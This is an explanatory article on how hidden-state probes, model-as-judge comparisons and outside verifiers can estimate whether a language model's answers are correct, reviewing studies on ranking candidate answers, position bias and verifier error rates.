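A language model processes text in layers, often around 30. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of a few thousand numbers, from the hidden states of the layer before it. The model then turns the last token's hidden state at the final layer into scores for the next token.

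Training a probe leaves the model itself unchanged. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect questions with known answers, have the model respond to them, and label each response correct or incorrect.
2. Run the model on each question with its response, and record the hidden state at one layer and one token.
3. Find the weights that best predict the labels from the recorded states.
4. Repeat this for other layers, and keep the layer that does best on a separate set of questions.
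5. Test the finished probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probe score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s))

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is the constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. If response A's state is (1, 0.5), s is 1 and the score is 0.73. If response B's state is (0.5, 1), s is −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the probe ranks A first.

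The order depends only on the difference between the two sums. The constant cancels, and so does anything the question contributes equally to both, however much it raises the pooled AUROC.

### The first probes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), popularized the idea that models have usable information about their own errors. The researchers found that models were fairly well calibrated when asked whether their own answers were true, the method behind P(True). They also trained models to predict whether the models knew the answer to a question. This prediction can't rank two answers to the same question because it doesn't depend on either answer.

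In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to tell true statements from false ones. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they gave both kinds of statement to two models with about 7 billion parameters and recorded hidden states from five of the 32 layers. They then trained a small neural network to classify statements from these hidden states, using statements about five topics, and tested it on another topic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports 71% accuracy for the network, compared with 53% for a prompt that included five examples and asked the model whether the statement was true.

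The researchers supplied the statements, so the model was not lying, despite the paper's title. The probe classified sentences the model had read, not answers it had given.

According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated ones. This failure would be expected if the probe tracked how well the words of a sentence go together rather than whether the sentence is true, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain nearly the same words. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested a probe of the same design on altered versions of statements and reached a similar conclusion, given in its subtitle, "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance".

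### Reading the answer token

To train a probe on a model's own responses, researchers must choose which token's hidden state to read. If the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token is part of a remark that could change without changing the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a second model to locate the exact answer, "Hartford" in this example, and read the hidden state there. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, with one response per question at temperature zero.

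The table shows AUROC values for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, on a test of what pronouns refer to, and on mathematics. The first two rows use scores computed from the model's output at the answer tokens.

| Score | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
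| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the exact answer did best on all three datasets, and the same was true for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe at the end of the question uses a hidden state computed before the model writes any of its response, so it gives every response to that question the same score, and its within-question discrimination, W, is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.82, about as high as that of the probe at the last token of the response. Orgad and colleagues point out that such a probe can't detect when sampled answers differ in correctness.

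Reading the hidden states at the exact answer instead of at the end of the question raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.20. That increase probably comes at least partly from the answer itself. But the experiment used only one response per question, so it can't separate the answer's contribution from a better estimate of how hard the question is.

The researchers ran a separate test with many answers to each question. They report that hidden states can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and that a model may repeatedly write a wrong answer even when its hidden states indicate the correct one.

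The choice of token may matter less for other purposes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tried three token positions and two places within each layer on 12 models and found the same trends throughout.

### Ranking candidate answers to one question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports the test most directly relevant to choosing between two answers. The test used W, weighted by question, but gave no credit for ties.

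The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and another language model judged each one against the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it.

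The training data makes it hard for a probe to succeed by recognising easy questions. It consists mostly of questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. Each question comes with that correct answer and an incorrect one sampled at a high temperature, so the question alone cannot predict the label.

In all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than response probability, its length-normalised version or P(True). P(True) was the best of those three output scores every time, and the probe's average improvement over it was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a 40% improvement would raise a value of 0.5 to 0.7.

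One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how six candidate answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored.

| Answer | Correct | Response probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
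| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Response probability orders three of them correctly, P(True) orders five correctly and ties one, and the probe orders all eight correctly. But all the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a rule that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones. The probe is therefore useful here for ranking answers but not for deciding whether to believe the top one.

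Better ranking produced only a few more correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% at temperature zero and 22.0% for a majority vote. Always picking a correct answer when the samples included one would have given 44.3%, so the probe achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over temperature zero. One reason is that a probe can rank most pairs of correct and wrong answers correctly and still give a wrong answer the highest score.

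For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, so no ranking could have selected a correct answer. For 9% of all questions, the probe would have ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, but the model never produced it.

This is good evidence that hidden states can help rank short factual answers. But the comparison included only three scores based on the model's output, and no classifier that used the text of the questions and answers. It shows that the probe did better than the model's own confidence, but not whether such a classifier could have done as well.

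### Errors that resemble correct recall

A probe that detects many errors may still be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on what it learned about the subject of the question. If someone asks where an obscure person was born, the model has little to draw on and may name an arbitrary city. If it answers "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, it is drawing on a strong and real association between Obama and Chicago. That answer is wrong, but the model may have produced it in much the same way as it would produce the correct answer, "Honolulu".

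Geva and colleagues (2023) had earlier divided factual recall into three steps. The early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's tokens. Attention, which moves information between tokens, then carries it to the last token of the prompt. Finally, the upper layers extract the requested attribute.

Cheang and colleagues tested whether an answer depended on this process by blocking attention from the subject's tokens. They measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities before the block, Q the set after it and M the average of the two, then

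divergence = ½ × sum of P ln(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q ln(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. If it lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 50% and only one other token gains, the divergence is about 0.10.

The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it were classed as association-driven errors, because they depended heavily on the subject, and those below it as unassociated errors. On 12,293 questions, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

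Existing detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for association-driven errors. The researchers also trained models to decline to answer when they would otherwise make either kind of error. The models declined 82% of the time for unassociated errors but only 33% for association-driven ones.

A single AUROC for all errors would hide this failure, because it is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how many there are of each, and only 16% of errors were association-driven. If the AUROC were 0.6 for association-driven errors and 0.9 for unassociated ones, for example, the overall AUROC would be 0.85. The failure is also more common for subjects that people are likely to ask about. Among subjects with the most-visited Wikipedia pages, 14% of answers were association-driven errors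 and 34% were unassociated ones, so nearly a third of the errors were of the kind that detectors miss.

The result partly reflects how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected association-driven errors for their heavy dependence on the subject, so attention from the subject is expected to matter as much for these errors as for correct answers. They acknowledge this and offer separate evidence. Disrupting the hidden states at the subject's tokens, or at the last token, also affected association-driven errors and correct answers in similar ways. The average size of the subject's hidden states was nearly the same for both, but about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers.

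The experiment used one answer per question, generated at temperature zero, so it compared answers to different questions and did not test whether a probe would rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" for the same prompt. If a probe mainly reflects how familiar the subject is, it should give similar scores to two answers about the same subject, and W should be low. Gekhman and colleagues' bus example suggests the opposite. "BMW" looks like an error caused by association, because the engine and the bus share a name, yet the probe ranked it below both correct answers. This may be because their probe was trained on pairs of answers to the same question, but one example isn't enough to tell.

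### When the output already contains the signal

A probe can also seem to reveal hidden information that is available from the model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems. Each listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it did not. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES to every problem.

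Its answers were therefore useless for telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its hidden states, trained on arguments with other logical structures, had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same problems. But the difference between the model's raw scores for YES and NO, which requires no probe, had an AUROC of 0.887.

Suppose the model's score for YES exceeds its score for NO by about 5 when the conclusion is valid and by about 4 when it is not. The model will always answer YES, since both differences are above zero. Someone who can see the scores can still separate the two groups by moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a single such threshold, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because the examples shifted the differences until about half were below zero.

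In larger models of the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to about 0.01, so most of the information the probe picked up was already in the output.

Every set of premises appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one, so a score that depended only on the premises would have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 from the conclusions alone, probably because some of the altered conclusions were implausible in any context. When the change only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe's AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence that the hidden states reflected whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

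This does not explain why Gekhman and colleagues' probe did better than P(True) on factual questions, because a badly placed threshold does not affect the order of P(True) scores. Output probabilities may be a better substitute for hidden states when a model checks a logical argument than when it recalls an obscure fact.

Villuri and colleagues found less support for probes when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. Ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could recognise many errors without following the logic.

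The labelling method also mattered. When the researchers counted any conclusion with the right keywords as correct, 15.7% passed, but only 5.5% passed strict grading by two other language models. A probe trained on the keyword labels appeared to work even on new problems, but it had partly learned to predict which words the conclusion contained.

### What hidden states add to everything else

A fairer test combines all the other available information into one predictor and then adds the hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The baseline combined the prompt, the answer given, the response's length, format and text, and scores including token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples.

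The questions were about cybersecurity. In the open recall task, the model had to name the standard identifier for a type of attack or weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The last column shows the gain in AUROC divided by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1.

| Model and task | Baseline AUROC | With hidden states | Gain | Share of possible gain |
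|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

The 95% interval for each gain lies above zero, so the hidden states added information. The gains on open recall are tiny mainly because the baseline was already almost perfect. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, because a classifier can learn which identifiers exist. The hidden states added a similar share of the possible gain in three of the four cases.

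The abstract gives gains of approximately 0.004 and 0.039, which are not averages of these results. The 0.039 matches Llama's gain on multiple choice after the researchers added the full text of the response to the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and including that explanation raised the baseline to 0.7689 and reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The 0.004 matches Llama's gain of 0.0040 on open recall, and also a gain of 0.0043 for Qwen when the researchers turned each identifier into a separate statement and probed that statement instead.

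A weak baseline can easily exaggerate the value of hidden states. The gain from hidden states fell by about a third, from 0.0596 to 0.0387, when the baseline included text that any reader could see. Li and colleagues also tried removing the token probabilities and sampling scores from the baseline. The apparent gain from hidden states grew, but the final predictions became worse.

Results for long reasoning are similar. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on two Qwen3 models' reasoning about hard mathematics problems. The probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter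 model. The probes' advantage was statistically detectable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states.

The larger model's probe was also worse at catching some errors than others. Subhnil and colleagues continued each wrong attempt many times from several points to see whether it could still have reached the right answer. The probe gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the attempts in which one step had put the right answer practically out of reach, compared with 47% of those in which the right answer had remained within reach at every point they checked.

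These tests show how much hidden states add when someone compares responses to many questions. None of them measured W, and hidden states could add more or less when both responses answer the same question.

### Two attempts at the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to testing a probe on two sampled responses with their reasoning. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it logic questions whose possible answers were True, False and Unknown, and sampled four responses to each.

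The probe used only the first 48 tokens of each response, and Kirin excluded responses that stated an answer within those tokens. On a first set of questions, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token certainty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin compared the probe with a stronger baseline that also used facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

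The same-question test shows that the probe did more than recognise hard questions, though that comparison might suggest it was mainly doing that. The test used 73 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, drawn from 43 questions that Kirin had kept out of the training data. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval 63.6% to 83.1%), compared with 52% for the baseline, which is close to chance. In a larger analysis of 237 pairs, the probe's figure was 71%.

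A W of 0.74 is higher than the 62% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found for P(True), although the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. But the information also seems to be available in the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a language model that Kirin trained to read the text ranked 72% correctly.

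Both the probe and the word counter may have been detecting how early a response states its final answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect response stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so the explanation still needs further study. If it is right, the probe would be of little use on questions where incorrect responses don't state their answers earlier.

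The result has not carried over to other settings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45.0% to 61.3%). On another version of the same model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46.2% to 67.3%). Kirin calls both results unresolved because they are compatible with either no signal or a modest one.

Kirin also tested a probe on complete responses, which is closer to the task of choosing between them. For 32 questions with four usable responses each, some correct and some not, the probe picked a correct response 27 times. Picking at random would succeed about 21 times, and a selector that used only features such as the response's length and whether it had a final-answer line succeeded 24 times. With so few questions, the difference between 27 and 24 could easily be chance.

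### What "no internal signal" can mean

People who say that a model has no internal signal of its own reliability could mean any of four things:

1. No signal exists: correct and incorrect responses do not differ in any way that a probe could detect.
2. No signal generalises: a probe that works on one set of questions fails on others.
3. No signal adds to the visible text: someone who reads the prompt and response carefully could do as well.
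4. The model does not use the signal: the information is present, but it does not guide the answer.

The models in these experiments can carry a reliability signal in their hidden states. Probes ranked competing answers to the same question better than chance in the studies by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kirin. But some tasks may produce no signal. Villuri and colleagues gave their smallest model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether the final position was correct. With four to six moves, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 and that of the model's output scores was 0.54, so there was almost no signal to find. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.70. The model had probably done part of the calculation on the short paths and very little on the long ones. Even so, a probe that fails is only weak evidence that no signal exists, because a different layer, a more flexible classifier or more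 training data might reveal one.

The evidence suggests that reliability signals in hidden states generalise only in limited cases. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. On tasks that need different skills, they did no better than token scores. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that even transfer between sets of factual questions depends on the model. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its advantage over guessing the more common outcome when Kazei moved it between three sets of questions without retraining, while probes on small Qwen and Gemma models lost most of theirs. Kazei's probes read the prompt before the model had written anything, so they couldn't have ranked two responses to the same prompt. Anyone using a probe on a new kind of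 question should expect to grade some responses to that kind of question first.

**Whether hidden states add to the visible text depends on the reader.** A model computes its hidden states from the text, so anyone with its weights can run it on the same prompt and response and recover them, apart from rounding differences. The question is therefore only interesting for a particular reader with limited abilities. Simple text features did better than probes when Villuri and colleagues' models wrote their own conclusions, and about as well in Kirin's same-question test. Adding hidden states to Li and colleagues' combined baseline improved it a little, and Subhnil and colleagues' probe did a little better than their text features. Gekhman and colleagues found the largest advantage for hidden states, but they didn't test a reader of the text. Hidden states may help more with short factual answers,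 where a wrong name looks much like the right one.

**The model does not use the signal.** The model that answered YES 1,200 times is the clearest case, since a small change to the threshold would have made its answers much more accurate. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied the same kind of gap in factual questions where a model favoured the wrong first token for an answer. In a substantial fraction of these cases, three different methods could pick out the correct token from the middle layers, against up to eight other answers of the same type. Raising the support for the correct token in the final hidden state to the level typical of successful answers made it the top choice for most of the failures in most of the models. Most of the full answers were still wrong, however, because getting the first token right often wasn't enough.

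Attempts to make a model use such a signal have had mixed results. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in which to push the hidden states, and none consistently produced more correct answers. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers found the internal values associated with truthful answers and kept them high. A LLaMA model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 36% to 65%.

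For a developer who wants the model to give better answers, it matters whether the model uses the signal. This matters much less to someone ranking two finished responses, because a probe can detect information that had no effect on the answer. That person needs to know whether the probe works on the kind of question being asked, and whether it ranks answers better than methods that take less compute.

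## Comparing the responses directly or checking them against outside evidence

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, but most people with two conflicting answers have only the text. They can ask the model which answer is more reliable, but its reply is another response that may be wrong and may change if they ask again. If the model prefers "ten" to "nine" as the number of primes between 100 and 150, that is evidence for "ten" only if such replies have usually picked the correct answer in other cases. A persuasive explanation doesn't replace that record, because the model could probably have written one for "nine" as well.

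Asking a model to choose between its own answers could still help, because recognising a correct answer is a different task from producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes failures of generation, such as naming London as the capital of France, from failures of verification, such as rejecting the statement "The capital of France is Paris" or accepting the same statement about London. The model's choice is useful to the extent that it can recognise its own errors.

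### Running a side-by-side comparison

Researchers call a model that compares responses a judge. A basic comparison has four steps:

1. Start a new conversation that contains only the question and the two responses, with neutral labels and nothing to show which model or settings produced them.
2. Ask which response is more likely to be correct, and allow "cannot tell" as a reply.
3. Ask again in another new conversation, with the responses in the opposite order.
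4. If the same response wins both times, record it as the preferred one. If the verdict changes with the order, record no ranking.

The third step addresses judges' tendency to favour a response because of its position. Suppose a judge recognises the correct response in 40% of mixed pairs (one correct response and one incorrect) and otherwise picks whichever comes first. This judge would pick the correct response in 70% of pairs if the order were random, and in all of them if the correct response always came first. When asked in both orders, it gives a consistent and correct verdict on 40% of pairs and contradicts itself on the other 60%. Its within-question discrimination, W, is still 0.7, because contradictory verdicts count as ties and each tie counts half, but the user can see which verdicts depended only on position.

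Swapping the order of the responses does not correct a judge's preference for features of the responses themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), citing work by Zheng and colleagues from 2023, notes that judges agree well with human preferences overall but are biased by an answer's position, its length and whether they wrote it. Length is a poor guide to correctness, so a judge that chooses by length will do little better than one that chooses at random. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested picking the longest or the shortest of five responses to mathematics problems. Compared with a random pick, this changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and whether the longest or the shortest did better varied among the three models tested.

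A response still shows its author's style when the author's name is hidden. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 12 models check each other's solutions, and found that a model accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were more similar to its own. When a judge compares two samples from the same model, a preference for that model's style may favour neither of them, but the judge can still accept a wrong answer that follows its own usual reasoning.

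### Whether models can choose among their own samples

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models from the Llama, GPT and other families could pick the best of their own answers. Each model wrote several answers to a question at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the answer it picked with that of a randomly chosen one. Only two of the 56 experiments showed a statistically significant improvement, of 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.3% for GPT-4-turbo and fell from 42.5% to 36.6% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

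These results are compatible with the models having some ability to choose the right answer. When GPT-4-turbo answers 93.6% of questions correctly, at most 12% of pairs of its answers contain one right and one wrong, so even a W of 0.7 would add only about 2.4 percentage points to accuracy when choosing between two. The Llama result is stronger evidence against this ability, because that model had plenty of room to improve. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates for trivia questions with correct answers to unrelated questions, the models chose much better than chance. They could evidently follow the instructions, so their difficulty was in recognising their own plausible mistakes.

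Newer models do better, and the way they make the comparison matters. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, compared two ways for a model to select among its own solutions. In one, the model rated each solution separately from 1 to 10. In the other, it saw two solutions together and rated both. To combine the results, the researchers gave each comparison a weight based on the gap between the ratings:

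weight = |rating of A − rating of B| ÷ 9

A small minimum weight ensured that near-ties still counted. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins. If it beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11 and its score is 0.67 ÷ 0.78, or 0.86. After every solution had been compared with a few others, the method used its remaining comparisons to pair solutions with similar scores, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does with players.

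| Test | Model | Accuracy with separate ratings | Accuracy with paired ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Programming contests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Software fixes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

For the software fixes, taking the first candidate gave 26.3%. The model had only the problem description and the proposed changes, and couldn't run the code. On the hardest problems in another programming set, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40.2% with a single response to 63.9% with 48 paired comparisons among 16 responses.

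Separate ratings often failed because too many solutions got the top score. In one example, the model gave 12 of 16 programs a score of 10 out of 10, but only four were correct. A paired comparison makes the model look for a difference between two programs, such as one being too slow for large inputs. Extra computation could explain part of the improvement, but paired ratings also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation. With 64 model calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming tests with paired ratings and 33% with separate ones.

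A judge can choose better than chance and still make the final answers worse. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a model chose among candidate plans for using software tools. In 181 cases, the most common plan was wrong but a correct one was among the top three. The model picked the correct plan in 90 of these cases, while random choice would be expected to pick it in 66. But across all the contested cases, the model overturned 175 correct majority decisions. The majority was right so often that improving on it would have required a much more accurate judge.

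### Putting all the answers in one question

In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) let the model compare several answers at once. They sampled extra answers to each question, grouped those with compatible meanings, and made each group an option in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". An answer's confidence score is the probability the model gives to the letter of its option.

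On a set of trivia questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.930 for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.737 when the model saw only the answer being assessed, which is essentially P(True). For Qwen2.5-32B, the values were 0.940 and 0.890. When the researchers listed every sampled answer as a separate option instead of grouping those with the same meaning, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.940 to 0.874, probably because equivalent options divided the probability between them.

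These values pool answers to different questions, so they don't show how well the method ranks the options within a question. The assessed answer also seems to have been listed first every time. A bias toward the first option would then raise all the assessed answers' scores. That might matter little when comparing answers to different questions, but it would distort a ranking of the options within a question, so anyone using the method to rank options should vary their order.

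### Comparing confidence across questions

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) also replaces ratings with comparisons, but it compares different questions. The model sees two questions with its answer to each and picks the one it is more confident it answered correctly. After up to 15 such comparisons per question, an algorithm turns the preferences into scores, as rating systems do for chess players.

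One of the algorithms uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that i is preferred to j = score of i ÷ (score of i + score of j)

If one question has a score of 3 and another has a score of 1, the model should prefer the first in 75% of comparisons. The algorithm fits scores to all the observed preferences, with a small penalty on extreme values. It doesn't need every possible pair, and it can handle contradictory preferences. Another algorithm, Elo, starts every question at the same score and adjusts them after each comparison, with larger adjustments for surprising results.

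Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy on only the most confident answers, then averaged it over every possible confidence cut-off. This average was 3.5 percentage points higher with the comparisons than with direct ratings, and 1.7 points higher than when combining several sampled answers and ratings.

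The method does not rank two answers to the same question, because each question enters the tournament with only one answer. Much of the signal also comes from the questions. GPT-4o scored 87.2% on the measure when it could see its answers and 81.9% when it judged only which question was harder. Direct ratings made with the answers visible scored 84.0%, only about two points more than judging difficulty alone. Using the same algorithms to rank responses A and B would require a tournament among responses to one prompt, as Singh and colleagues did.

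### Outside checks

A judge that reads only the two responses gets no new information about the world. An outside check, such as running a program or consulting a reference work, can provide some. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a response, whether an outside check or another model.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code against tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs |
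| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the formal premises | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Consulting a source | The source agrees with the answer | Errors in the source, or a source about another person or year |
| Trained verifier | The response resembles responses graded as correct | Kinds of error that were rare in its training data |
| Different model | Another model accepts or reaches the same answer | Errors that both models make |

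For the primes question, a short program that tests every number from 100 to 150 is better evidence than any judge's opinion. Many questions have no such check, and the checks that exist sometimes accept wrong responses or reject correct ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss unusual inputs, while programs that grade mathematics often recognise only some valid responses. A grader that expects "0.5" might reject "1/2".

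Unit tests can also miss more errors when a better model writes the code. Iyengar looked at programs that failed an extended set of tests and counted how many had passed the original, smaller set. The share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes were probably subtler, so the tests caught fewer of them. The tests' error rate on one model's responses can therefore be a badly wrong estimate of their error rate on another's.

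Sometimes a check provides no evidence about whether an answer is correct. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tried substituting proposed answers into the equations given at the start of each problem. For 569 of 570 problems, those equations did not determine the answer without further geometric reasoning. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) used tests of the model's reasoning to choose between two candidate answers to each of 1,319 questions. The tests settled the choice for only 90 questions, and accuracy rose from 27.8% to 29.0%, a change that was not statistically significant.

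Another option is to replace a doubtful answer with a new attempt, but this can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a check flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. If second attempts correct 20% of the wrong answers and spoil 30% of the correct ones, that is 12 answers in each direction. The number of correct answers stays the same, even though most of the flagged answers were wrong.

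Trained verifiers can be very accurate on the kind of problem they were built for. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on prompts whose 32 sampled responses included both correct and incorrect ones, so the verifier could not score well just by recognising easy questions. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it cut the error rate of a majority vote from 24.7% to 3.1%. The improvement came from puzzles where most responses were wrong. On school mathematics problems where most responses were correct, the majority vote was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%.

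Lu and colleagues found that models could improve results more by checking answers to Sudoku puzzles, logic problems and mathematics than by checking answers to factual questions. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still easily check a completed grid. But checking who recorded an obscure song takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, so for factual questions a good source is likely to be more useful than having the same model check the answer.

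### What a verifier's verdict is worth

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, we would expect:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

A response that the verifier accepts has a 75% chance of being correct (36/48), and one that it rejects has an 8% chance (4/52). If the verifier accepts A and rejects B, A is the better choice.

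Suppose the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the model and accepts 60% of wrong responses instead of 20%. It still accepts 36 of the 40 correct responses, but also 36 of the 60 wrong ones. An accepted response now has only a 50% chance of being correct, and a rejected one has a 14% chance (4/28). A test that used only correct responses would not reveal the problem, because the verifier accepts as many of them as before.

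The shared errors also make the verifier less useful for choosing between two responses. If its errors on the two are independent and exactly one response is correct, the verifier that accepts 20% of wrong responses accepts only the correct one 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), accepts only the wrong one 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2) and gives both the same verdict 26% of the time. Counting half of those ties as correct choices, its W is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. If it accepts 60% of wrong responses, W falls to 0.65. Choosing between two responses would then raise accuracy from 40% to about 47%, compared with 57% when it accepts 20%.

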